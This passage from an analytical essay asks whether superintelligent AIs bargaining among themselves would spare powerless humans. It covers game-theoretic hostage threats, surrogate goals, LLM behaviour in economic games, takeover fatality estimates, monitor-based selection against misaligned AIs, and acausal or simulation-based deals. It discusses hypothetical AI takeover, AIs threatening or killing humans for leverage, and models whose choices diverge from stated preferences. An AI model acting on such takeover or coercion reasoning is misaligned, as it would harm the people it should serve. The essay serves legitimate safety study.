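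Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may be right about this but is more interested in what niceness consists of. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens, whose society did things Fridman would find terrible. They agreed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape. Carlsmith's explanation is that a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. The aliens don't want to die, which is a reason not to kill them even if their goals seem pointless.

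An AI could share many human ideas about what makes a good world and still be dangerous to the people already in it. A classical utilitarian, for example, wants as much happiness as possible, and human bodies are an inefficient way to produce it. With enough power, such an agent would have a reason to turn humans into something that produced more happiness from the same matter, much as a paperclip maximiser would turn them into paperclips.

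Carlsmith thinks respect for boundaries protects people from this. If some law-abiding people spent all their spare money on paperclips, their neighbours might think it a terrible waste, but a liberal society would still let them do what they liked with their own garages. Respect for boundaries has exceptions (parents can't abuse their children at home), and it needs some account of who owns what. Carlsmith doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would independently come to respect boundaries.

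Giving weight to others' preferences and respecting their boundaries can lead to different decisions. If A cares slightly about C in the land example, it will compare C's loss with what it could do with the land, and it might move C to a smaller plot if C would be nearly as happy there. If A respects C's boundaries, it won't bargain over C's 30 units. A and B would then divide only the other 70, however much they wanted C's land. But respect for boundaries wouldn't help C if A believed that C had no right to the land, and empires have often used similar beliefs to justify displacing people.

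### How language models play

Today's AI systems didn't evolve, but they learned from text written by people, who did, so they may have picked up some human niceness. Researchers have tested them with many of the same games used to study people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic situations. In a 2024 study from that collection, Mei and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with data from more than 88,000 people in games including the ultimatum and dictator games. The models' choices showed more concern for the other player than people's did.

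Newer results are less consistent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that no model's giving in the dictator game matched human data. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemmas, but every model tested either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. In a public goods game, where players can pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, people usually contribute less over time. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less.

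In a version where players could pay to punish each other, models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs. The models that spent the most on it also had the largest falls in contributions. This is a bad sign for arrangements like Vanderschraaf's, in which the threat of punishment is supposed to protect the vulnerable. But the evidence is only a correlation across eleven models, and superintelligences would presumably use punishment more skilfully.

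The same model can also look fair or selfish depending on a sentence in its instructions. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models reject low ultimatum offers, as people do, unless researchers tell them to act as purely rational maximisers. In the CoopEval experiments, models given similar instructions rarely cooperated in single games.

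A model's choices can also differ from the preferences it states when asked. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences both from what they said and from what they chose in games, and the choices implied almost no altruism. In some games the models' partners did well anyway because their interests aligned, but a powerless third party whose land the others want can't rely on aligned interests.

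Models may look gentler in bargaining experiments than they would be with better training for the task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a three-player game of trading coloured chips. GPT-4o mostly offered cautious trades that gave its partners a good deal, while people made offers that followed norms of fairness and were refused more often. Both GPT-4o and the people did worse overall than a simple program that estimated what the others wanted and tried to maximise its own gain. The program made aggressive offers, which the others often refused. None of the players was powerless, so even the program had to leave its partners something.

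Companies also have reasons to make their models less generous. An AI that gives away money in a negotiation is usually giving away its user's money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), people thought a model making an offer for someone should be neither stingy nor too generous, and they didn't object to a model rejecting unfair offers. An agent trained to meet these expectations would protect its user's share but might have little reason to consider bystanders.

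All of this is weak evidence about superintelligences. Ultimatum and dictator games are famous, so a model has probably read about how people play them, and when it splits the points equally it may only be repeating the usual answer. The points are worth nothing to it, and it might behave differently if the outcome affected its goals. It may also guess that it is being tested. And a model can write the way a kind person would without being kind.

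A superintelligence would probably also have had far more training in achieving difficult goals, and might have redesigned itself. Either could remove habits learned from human text, or preserve them if the AI valued them. The selfish results are no better as a guide, since many come from models that researchers told to be selfish. Even if superintelligences inherited human restraint, it might have the same limits as in the experiments, where people were fairly generous to a powerless person when the decision was theirs alone, but much less so when they were bargaining with someone who could say no.

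## What happens if one of the bargainers cares about the third party?

A superintelligence that cared about humans would be in much the same position as Schwaninger's generous bargainers, who wanted to help someone with no say but had to reach an agreement with a partner who might not want to. Humans would still have no leverage, but a loss to them would also be a loss to one of the bargainers, who would therefore take it into account.

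Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of resources, and each unit is worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. Keeping humans alive uses up 5 units. A doesn't care about humans, but B values their survival as much as 20 units of resources. If talks fail, neither agent gets anything and humans die.

If A and B agree to let humans die, their utilities add up to 100. If they agree to spare them, they have only 95 units of resources to divide, but the value B puts on human survival brings the total utility to 115. The Nash solution therefore spares humans and gives each agent a utility of 57.5. A gets 57.5 units of resources, while B gets 37.5 and values human survival at another 20.

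B would have had 50 units if it didn't care, so it gives up 12.5 by caring. Human upkeep takes 5 of those, and the other 7.5 go to A. B gives A these extra units because caring gives B more to lose if talks fail. If humans would survive a breakdown anyway, without either agent using any units, B's disagreement payoff would be 20. A and B would then get 47.5 units each, so A would provide half of the upkeep.

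Humans survive in this example because B values their survival more than what must be given up for it, and because A needs B's agreement. An agent that cared about humans but was powerless couldn't protect them.

### Care creates a hostage

In the land example, A gained nothing by threatening to burn the village, because B didn't care about the villagers. Now B does care. Suppose A can credibly threaten that, if there is no deal, it will keep humans alive and torture them, which B considers as bad as losing 40 units. B's disagreement payoff falls from 0 to −40. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, as in Nash's threat model, so A gets

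$$\frac{115 + 0 - (-40)}{2} = 77.5$$

and B gets 37.5.

| Situation | A's resources | B's resources | B's utility | Humans under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B doesn't care about humans | 50 | 50 | 50 | Die |
| B cares, and humans live if talks fail | 47.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 | Live |
| B cares, and humans die if talks fail | 57.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 | Live |
| B cares, and A tortures humans if talks fail | 77.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | Live |

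Even if torturing humans would cost A 10 units, A would still get 72.5.

When the two agents reach a deal, B pays the ransom and humans come to no harm. But if talks fail, humans are tortured, which wouldn't have happened if nobody had cared about them. On B's scale, survival is worth 20, extinction 0 and torture −40, so if talks fail more than a third of the time, humans do worse on average than they would with an uncaring B. In the earlier example of two agents that might lock in incompatible demands, talks failed about 18% of the time. At that rate the average is about 9, but nearly a fifth of the outcomes are worse than extinction.

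B might also decide that humans would be better off dead. If it killed them painlessly before the talks began, A would have no hostage and the agents would split the 100 units equally, giving B a utility of 50 instead of 37.5. This is true of any threat that B considers worse than a loss of 15.

B could avoid all this by hiding that it cares about the third party, but that would be difficult if A can read its mind. The transparency that lets superintelligences trust each other's promises would also let them see what the others most want to protect.

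### Refusing to give in

The most direct remedy is for B to commit never to concede more because of a threat. If A knows this before it makes any commitment of its own, it gains nothing by threatening, and the two agents return to 57.5 each. But if A commits first, or doesn't believe B, it carries out the threat when B refuses, and humans suffer.

B could be a little less firm. When A demands 77.5, B could accept 74% of the time and otherwise let the talks fail. The demand would then get A about 57.4 on average, slightly less than asking for a fair share would. So A has no reason to make the demand, but if it does so by mistake, there is a 26% chance that the talks fail and A tortures humans.

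B also has to decide what counts as a threat. A threat is usually defined as a harmful act that the other side would have no interest in except as a way to apply pressure. Torturing humans fits this definition, but killing them for the 5 units they use doesn't, because A wants those units anyway. So even an agent that never gives in to threats would still hand A the premium of 7.5.

The bargaining rule could instead be designed to resist threats. It could set the disagreement point at what would happen if each agent pursued its own goals and ignored the effect on the talks. Gauthier's starting position, which also excludes threats, has a similar purpose. In the example, A would simply take the humans' resources, so the disagreement payoffs would be 0 and 0. But A gets 20 units less under such a rule than it could by making threats, so it will accept the rule only if B refuses to bargain any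 other way. A could also get around the rule by giving itself a real desire to torture humans, because it would then torture them regardless of the talks.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving threats a harmless target. An agent adds a meaningless goal to its utility function, hoping that others will threaten this "honeypot" instead of what it originally cared about. For example, B might make itself hate the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If B hates the sphere as much as human torture, and making the sphere is no harder for A than torturing humans, A can threaten to make the sphere instead.

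A still gets 77.5, so the surrogate goal doesn't reduce what B gives up. But if talks fail, the universe now gains a platinum sphere and nobody is tortured. Humans in the example would still die in that case, because A would take their resources.

B's new goal has to be credible, since A won't threaten to make a sphere if it thinks B is only pretending to mind. The two threats also have to be about equally attractive to A. If they are exactly equal, A might still choose to threaten humans. B could discourage this by being slightly less willing to give in to threats against humans, but that would put humans in more danger if A ignored the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat is. B might therefore choose a sphere that is too hard to make, or one so easy to make that it attracts threats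 A would never have made against humans.

An advantage of a surrogate goal over refusing all threats is that it leaves A no worse off, so A has no reason to stop B from adopting one. B also doesn't have to work out whether A's threats are likely to succeed.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in equally often in both versions but ignore pointless threats, such as one to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

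Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to respond to surrogate threats as it responded to ordinary ones;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals;
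- the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the translation.

They ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in. Fine-tuning made the model's responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse.

A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat. Otherwise, a model with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might waste its user's time campaigning against an artist who burned banknotes. To test for this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. The three-step procedure changed how often models acted to save the money by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was about 9 points for fine-tuned models. With the simple prompt, it was a little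 over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and more than 10 if it didn't. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so Oesterheld and colleagues favour it overall.

These results show that a model can treat two very different threats alike without changing much else. They don't show that a threatener would switch to the harmless surrogate threat, because no second agent was choosing what to threaten. The model could only give in or not, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. In early tests some seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to rewrite their instructions.

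### Is one caring agent enough?

If there are many superintelligences, only some of them may care about humans. The philosopher Dung points out that humans might survive even if none of them cared, because AIs that didn't coordinate much could stop one another from taking control. That protection would disappear if the AIs reached an agreement. A minority that cared about humans could help them more, since it would have a say in the agreement.

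In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reply to Dung with a simple model of how much such a minority might achieve. In it, each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humans have a 10% chance of survival. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be aligned. If the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones should get about a tenth of all resources, which is enough to keep humans alive. For anyone averse to risk, a guaranteed tenth of all resources is much better than a 10% chance of getting all of them.

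The model assumes that the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent. If developers all use similar training methods, the AIs may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and having many of them would be no safer than having one.

Cappelen and colleagues themselves give three reasons why the real odds could be worse. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned AIs might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Making the aligned AIs safe might also have left them less capable, so they would get a smaller share. The hostage example adds a fourth reason: misaligned AIs could take much of what the aligned ones had by threatening to harm humans.

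Mohseni disagrees that a few aligned AIs would be enough, for two reasons. The first is that AIs might leave the care of humans to one another. Suppose B values human survival at 20, another agent values it at 8, and upkeep still costs 5. Either would pay alone, but each would rather the other paid, because humans survive whoever pays. In Mohseni's version, where AIs can give any amount, an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has.

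This becomes a bigger problem if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. The AIs that care most give up resources to support the humans on the other AIs' behalf, so they grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources cares no more than a single AI would need to, the humans' share eventually falls to or below the minimum that keeps them as well off as before AI. In the earlier table, that level of care was 0.985 for an AI with a capability of 100.

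The second part of the objection is that new variants of AI will appear, and those that give humans nothing may spread. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans a share $x_a$ of their resources. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of what it has. On average, an aligned AI keeps $1 - x_a$ and a misaligned one keeps $1 - \sigma q$. Misaligned AIs therefore spread if and only if

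$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

If aligned AIs leave humans a quarter of their resources and monitors catch half of all misaligned AIs, the monitors have to take at least half of what each AI they catch owns.

If the monitors are AIs from the same population, some of them will be misaligned too. Let $z$ be the misaligned fraction, and suppose the chance of detection falls from $q_0$ to $q_0(1-z)$. If $\sigma q_0$ is greater than $x_a$, there is a tipping point at

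$$z^{\dagger} = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

With $x_a = 0.25$ and $\sigma q_0 = 0.5$, the tipping point is a half. Misaligned AIs die out if they start below it and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. While humans are still in charge, developers can also act as monitors by retiring misaligned AIs.

Cappelen and colleagues assume that the AIs divide resources once, while Mohseni assumes that AIs that keep more resources keep growing faster. If the AIs made a binding and permanent division of everything within reach, an AI that gave some of its share to humans would have less to spend, but the other AIs wouldn't displace it. An AI's care for humans is much less secure while there are still unclaimed resources to race for.

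How much humans need matters just as much. If aligned AIs leave humans only a billionth of their resources, an expected penalty of more than a billionth is enough to stop misaligned AIs from spreading. Even with no penalty, if each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps, a misaligned AI would need about 700 million rounds of growth to double in size relative to an aligned one.

### How little care would be enough?

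Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could burn living things for energy, collect the sunlight they depend on, and stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

In a comment, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the AI would gain almost nothing by killing humans, and guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month, because it would have to develop more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years. If the AI has about ten billion years to reach them, a month's delay reduces its resources by roughly one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

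A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on other goals that do little for their own survival. So Christiano thinks that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources at stake. If so, it is crucial to know whether an AI would care at all, and Christiano doesn't know of a plausible theory of AI psychology that confidently rules out its caring.

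But a small share of all resources can still be a large amount. Keeping humans alive took a fixed 5 units in the example, whereas the resources lost to a delay grow with the total the AI could reach. If A and B were dividing a trillion units and sparing humans took a billionth of them, that would be 1,000 units. B values human survival at only 20, so it would let them die. Slight care saves humans from this only if the AI is willing to give up a fixed fraction of its resources however rich it becomes, or if extra resources matter less to it as it gets richer.

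Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but an AI at war with its equals could lose most of its share. Slight care for humans therefore helps them much more if the AIs have reached an agreement. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down.

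In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. Greenblatt attributed 15 percentage points of that extinction risk to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, about 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people.

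Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from their own preferences or from payment by distant agents. He also thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, be in an industrial race that they couldn't coordinate to slow down, or never get around to acting on such a minor preference. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

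These are rough personal guesses, and others disagree strongly. One commenter on the notes put the chance that training would make AIs care enough at about 1%. The commenter argued that if developers could instil care precise enough to protect real humans, they could probably have prevented the takeover.

### What would it care about?

In the same exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something similar to humans, but he doubted that existing humans would be the best way to satisfy that preference. People who decided to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals and change other things to their taste, and the result would be quite different from nature today. An AI might likewise replace humanity with a copy it liked better, which Soares would count as killing us.

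Even an AI that cared about actual people might not preserve their way of life. According to Redwood Research, an AI that cared very weakly could let the oceans boil while it kept people in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of all resources, while keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. An AI that cares less is more likely to choose the option that uses fewer resources.

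In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano describes a different kind of care. He says that humans care a little about the preferences of other agents they interact with, even powerless ones. This is close to what Carlsmith means by niceness, and an agent that had it wouldn't accept an improved copy of humanity as a substitute. Soares's objection is weaker against this kind of care, but an AI would have to have learned something more specific.

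One advantage of slight care over strong care is that it attracts smaller threats. Suppose B cared a third as much as in the original example, so that it valued human survival at 6.7 and torture at −13.3. It would still spend the 5 units on upkeep, but A could gain only 6.7 units by threatening torture, compared with 20 before. If A would lose 15 units by carrying out the threat, threatening B would be worthwhile in the original example but not in this one.

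## Could distant or hypothetical trading partners pay for the powerless to be spared?

In the last section, B could protect humans because A needed B's agreement. If no nearby agent cares about humans, a distant one might, perhaps in a part of the universe that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some writers on AI safety think such an agent could trade with a superintelligence on Earth to have humans spared, and Greenblatt listed this as one possible motive for keeping them alive.

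### A trade without contact

Suppose two superintelligences are so far apart that they can never communicate. P wants paperclips and G wants gardens. P has a planet with rich soil and little metal, while G has one with poor soil and plenty of metal. Their payoffs, with P's first, are:

| | G makes paperclips | G plants gardens |
|---|---|---|
| P plants gardens | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| P makes paperclips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

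This is another prisoner's dilemma, so if they choose independently, they get 1 each instead of 3.

Now suppose each can predict how the other will decide. P can plant gardens if it predicts that G will make paperclips in return, and make paperclips itself if not. If G follows the matching policy, both can get 3. This is acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. DupocBot cooperates with its copy in a similar way, but P has to predict G without seeing G's code.

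P has to work out that G probably exists, what G wants and how G reasons, and it has to care about paperclips it will never see. Andrew Critch argues that agents can prove things about each other, as DupocBot does, and so avoid a regress in which P simulates G, which simulates P, and so on.

If humans lived on P's planet, they would have nothing to offer in this trade. But if G wanted them alive more than it wanted gardens, P would spare them to get more paperclips.

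### An AI that only thinks it has won

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list about AI that humans could make an offer of this kind themselves, before they knew whether they would be able to keep it. Nelson imagined that in 2040 people would either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one, which would turn the Earth into computers to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. People would promise in advance that, if they got the friendly AI, they would have it simulate the rogue AI they might have built, with the same goals and evidence. They would switch the simulated AI off if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish its calculation if it became friendly. A real rogue AI that had read about the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the simulated one.

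On the blog that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson calculates how much an AI would have to doubt that its world is real before sparing humans became the better choice. Suppose it gets a payoff of 1 if it takes over the real world with no regard for humans, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonably free. If it is in a simulation, it still gets 0.999 for sparing them but 0 for ruthlessness. Sparing them is then better if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is above 0.1%.

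Nelson thought this would probably fail but might still be worth attempting. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it might be in a simulation, or it might dismiss the idea, as most people do. It might create many simulated copies of itself. It might also care only about things outside any simulation. Simulated paperclips may be worthless to an AI that wants real ones, although an AI that wants to calculate a number could still get the right answer in a simulation.

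The post's title refers to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, but admits that this conclusion doesn't sit entirely comfortably with him. Nelson doubts that Elga would really give in.

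The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a related idea, "anthropic capture", in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI that thinks it may well be in a simulation might do what it guesses the simulators want, even if there are no simulators and no one has promised it anything. But it has to guess what they would reward, and as Nate Soares has pointed out, they could just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively, or for making corkscrews.

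### Ten planets for one

Nelson's plan relies partly on a threat, and an AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers the AI a payment instead. The plan has four steps:

1. Humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
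3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does. It should prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, but otherwise leave humans unharmed. It should also rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and do so before it is capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it does all this, they give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

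A real AI that followed this course would give up one planet and could still take the rest of the universe. If it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is $s$, it does better by sparing humans when

$$10s > 1 - s,$$

which means that $s$ has to be greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. An AI that killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds as software would still get 2 planets. These incentives are weak during the takeover, because an AI racing against rivals has most of the universe to lose. It would still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances.

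The number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that cares only about real paperclips. A million simulations with a reward of 10 planets each give it the same incentive as one simulation with a reward of 10 million planets. Matolcsi accepts this, but would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons more like a person and considers how likely it is to be in a simulation.

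A commenter on the post objects that an AI that wins can run simulations too. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of winning and would run 1,000 simulations if they won. If the AI would also run 1,000 if it won, but reward its copies for ruthlessness, a young AI would be nine times as likely to be in one of the AI's simulations as in one of the humans'. Humans therefore can't gain much by running more simulations, and what they can offer depends on how often they win and how much they give in return when they do.

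### Why a rock gets nothing

Matolcsi was replying to an argument that Soares made in 2022. Some people had suggested that an AI using logical decision theory would leave humans a few stars, since such agents can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Soares answered that they cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. They defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing either way. In the example with the gardens, defecting would earn them 4 instead of 3.

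Soares makes the same point with Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will also take a second box containing $1,000. An agent using logical decision theory leaves the $1,000 behind if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if the predictor fills the closed box regardless, the agent takes both. So the agent gives up the $1,000 only if its choice is linked to the predictor's conduct, though even a very weak link is enough.

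Once an AI has taken over, powerless humans can offer it nothing in return for sparing them. They could have based their earlier decision to build or release it on how it would later treat them, but only if they had understood its mind well enough to predict this. Soares thinks they couldn't have.

Other players might still respond to how the AI treats rocks. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the players it meets are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the same payoffs, an agent that is kind to rocks gets 3 every time. An agent that exploits rocks gets 4 from each rock but only 1 from each other player, so its average is $1 + 3r$. The AI should therefore be kind to rocks unless they make up more than two thirds of the players.

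Soares counts players by the resources at stake, and thinks this makes exploitation the better policy. If humans asked for half of the reachable universe, all the aliens who might object would probably have less than that to offer between them. This argument is strong against humans getting half the universe but weaker against their keeping only the Earth, because the outsiders then have to offer the AI only slightly more than the Earth is worth to it.

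### What sparing humans costs

Soares roughly estimates that a star system holds only about one part in a trillion trillion of the resources in the reachable universe. The AI may lose more from the delay that Christiano described. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies become unreachable every year. If aliens are also expanding towards us, the AI might lose as much as one part in 100 million of the reachable resources from a year's delay.

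Let $c$ be the fraction of its resources that the AI gives up by sparing humans, $w$ the fraction of worlds in which humans succeed, and $f$ the fraction of their resources that successful humans spend on paying AIs. Sparing humans benefits the AI if

$$wf > (1-w)\,c.$$

The winners have to pay at least this much for a year's delay:

| Worlds in which humans succeed | If a year costs 1 in 5 billion | If a year costs 1 in 100 million |
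|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 | Everything they have |

If everyone alive today got an equal share of the universe, 80 people could together provide one part in 100 million of it by giving up their whole shares. So unless humans almost always fail, a small minority of those who succeed could provide enough.

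Soares objected that the winners wouldn't know which AI to compensate, because some AIs would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that they could choose at random from the AIs that humans might have built. If there were 1,000 equally likely goals, an AI with one of them would be compensated in only a thousandth of the successful worlds, but it would also have taken over in only a thousandth of the failed ones, so the number of goals wouldn't affect whether the trade was worthwhile. After Matolcsi proposed a bet on this, Soares largely accepted that AIs should take such trades as long as the simulations are convincing.

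They also disagreed about how small $w$ might be. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches that all exist. Soares points out that being 50% sure humans will succeed doesn't mean that they succeed in half of the branches, because the outcome may already depend almost entirely on facts such as how hard AI alignment is. If success would take as much luck as 75 coin flips all coming up heads, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed, and the winners would have too little to trade for even a second's delay.

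Greenblatt replied that the fraction can't be that small if one counts branches that split off a few decades ago. Suppose a good safety researcher reduces the risk of disaster by one part in 10 billion, and a single quantum event 35 years ago determined whether that researcher would be born. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, at least about one branch in 10 billion would then succeed. Soares agreed that luck could change much more over decades than over the last few years. But the further back one goes, the more failed civilisations there are for each successful one to rescue, and the less the survivors may think of the victims as their own people.

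### Insurance for civilisations

Greenblatt also suggested that other species might pay. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it can control its own AI could agree with others in the same position that those who succeed will pay to save those who fail. They don't need to make this agreement explicitly, because each successful civilisation can work out afterwards what it would have agreed to.

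If evolved species control 1% of all resources and spend a millionth of that on rescues, AIs could expect payments worth one part in 100 million, enough to cover a year's delay even by the higher estimate. Soares summarised a less generous version. In it, one civilisation in 1,000 succeeds and pays a millionth of its resources, and the AI charges 1,000 times as much to cover distance, fees and better offers from other buyers. This leaves a trillionth of the universe, which would buy a great many star systems but, at Ord's rate, less than two days' delay. An AI might accept that much to keep scans of people's brains, but probably not to keep the Earth habitable while it built its first factories.

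Soares gave several reasons why the payment might be even smaller. If alignment is very hard, most members of the insurance pool will fail together. Civilisations competent enough to succeed might also realise they were better risks than the rest before they joined. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour who tries to join a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt answered that one would want to join at age ten, before starting to smoke.

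Greenblatt accepts Soares's argument that decision theory won't give humans a large share of the universe. They disagree much more about shares between a millionth and a trillionth, which could still determine whether anyone survives. Soares allows that a few people's minds might end up with friendly aliens, but thinks this is too speculative to mention in every warning about AI. Greenblatt thinks that paying for humans to be spared has a good chance of working, and that warnings that AI will kill literally everyone should take account of it.

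### Would the strong accept a norm that protects the weak?

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a broader form of cooperation than individual trades. It argues that someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to expect a sufficiently similar player to cooperate too. A very large universe may contain many such players, and if we take their values into account, we have more reason to expect them to take ours into account. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might expect that if it protects the weak, similar agents elsewhere will too.

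Critch thinks civilisations could work out which norms most others would accept, a process Critch calls "acausal normalcy". The most promising candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before entering its territory. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may already have norms based on their preferences or agreements, and that we should build a superintelligence that respects those norms. They might not favour humans, and Bostrom warns against insisting that human norms prevail at all costs. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, argues that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would reason alike.

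Suppose A, B and C in the original land example have to decide whether to adopt such a norm before they know which of them will be powerless. Without the norm, the strong take everything, and the three positions are worth 55, 45 and 0 units of land. If the strong instead leave the weak party's land alone, the positions are worth 40, 30 and 30. The average is 33.3 in both cases, so an agent that values land in proportion to its area has no reason to prefer the norm. An agent whose utility is the square root of its land does prefer it, because its average utility rises from 4.7 to 5.8.

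A paperclip maximiser is more like the first agent. It would accept a trade that gave it more than it gave up, but it wouldn't insure against being weak for its own sake.

Most superintelligences would also know a lot about their own rank. Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment about whether an agent should act on what it knows. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor will give you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for $5. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth about $500,000 on average, but now paying just makes you $5 poorer.

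An agent that acts on its current knowledge refuses to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, a version of logical decision theory, pays, because it chooses the policy that looked best before it learned the result. Such an agent might also follow a norm that it would have chosen before it knew its own strength. Wei Dai, who devised this approach, no longer fully endorses it but doesn't know of a better one.

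Even an updateless superintelligence has to decide which possibilities to consider. It might ask how often an agent with its own goals ends up powerless. Most powerless parties may be evolved species like humans, and very few may be paperclip maximisers, so a norm that protects the weak would mostly protect agents that don't share its goals. A superintelligence may have had almost no chance of being in our position, unlike the even odds of the fair coin in the thought experiment.

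A superintelligent AI might be less sure how it compares with aliens it hasn't met. If sparing humans takes one part in 100 million of its resources, a slightly larger chance that stronger aliens would otherwise take everything is enough to justify sparing them. But other aliens might punish the AI for arriving late or for leaving useful resources idle, so it would need some reason to think that aliens who defend the weak are more common or more powerful than those. Critch doesn't claim that any such reason is strong enough to protect us, and strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey norms that protect the weak.

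### Who would pay?

Matolcsi's plan doesn't require the AI on Earth to care about humans or accept any norm. But it depends on people in the worlds where humans succeed giving up resources to save people in other worlds. An AI that predicts they won't has no reason to spare anyone.

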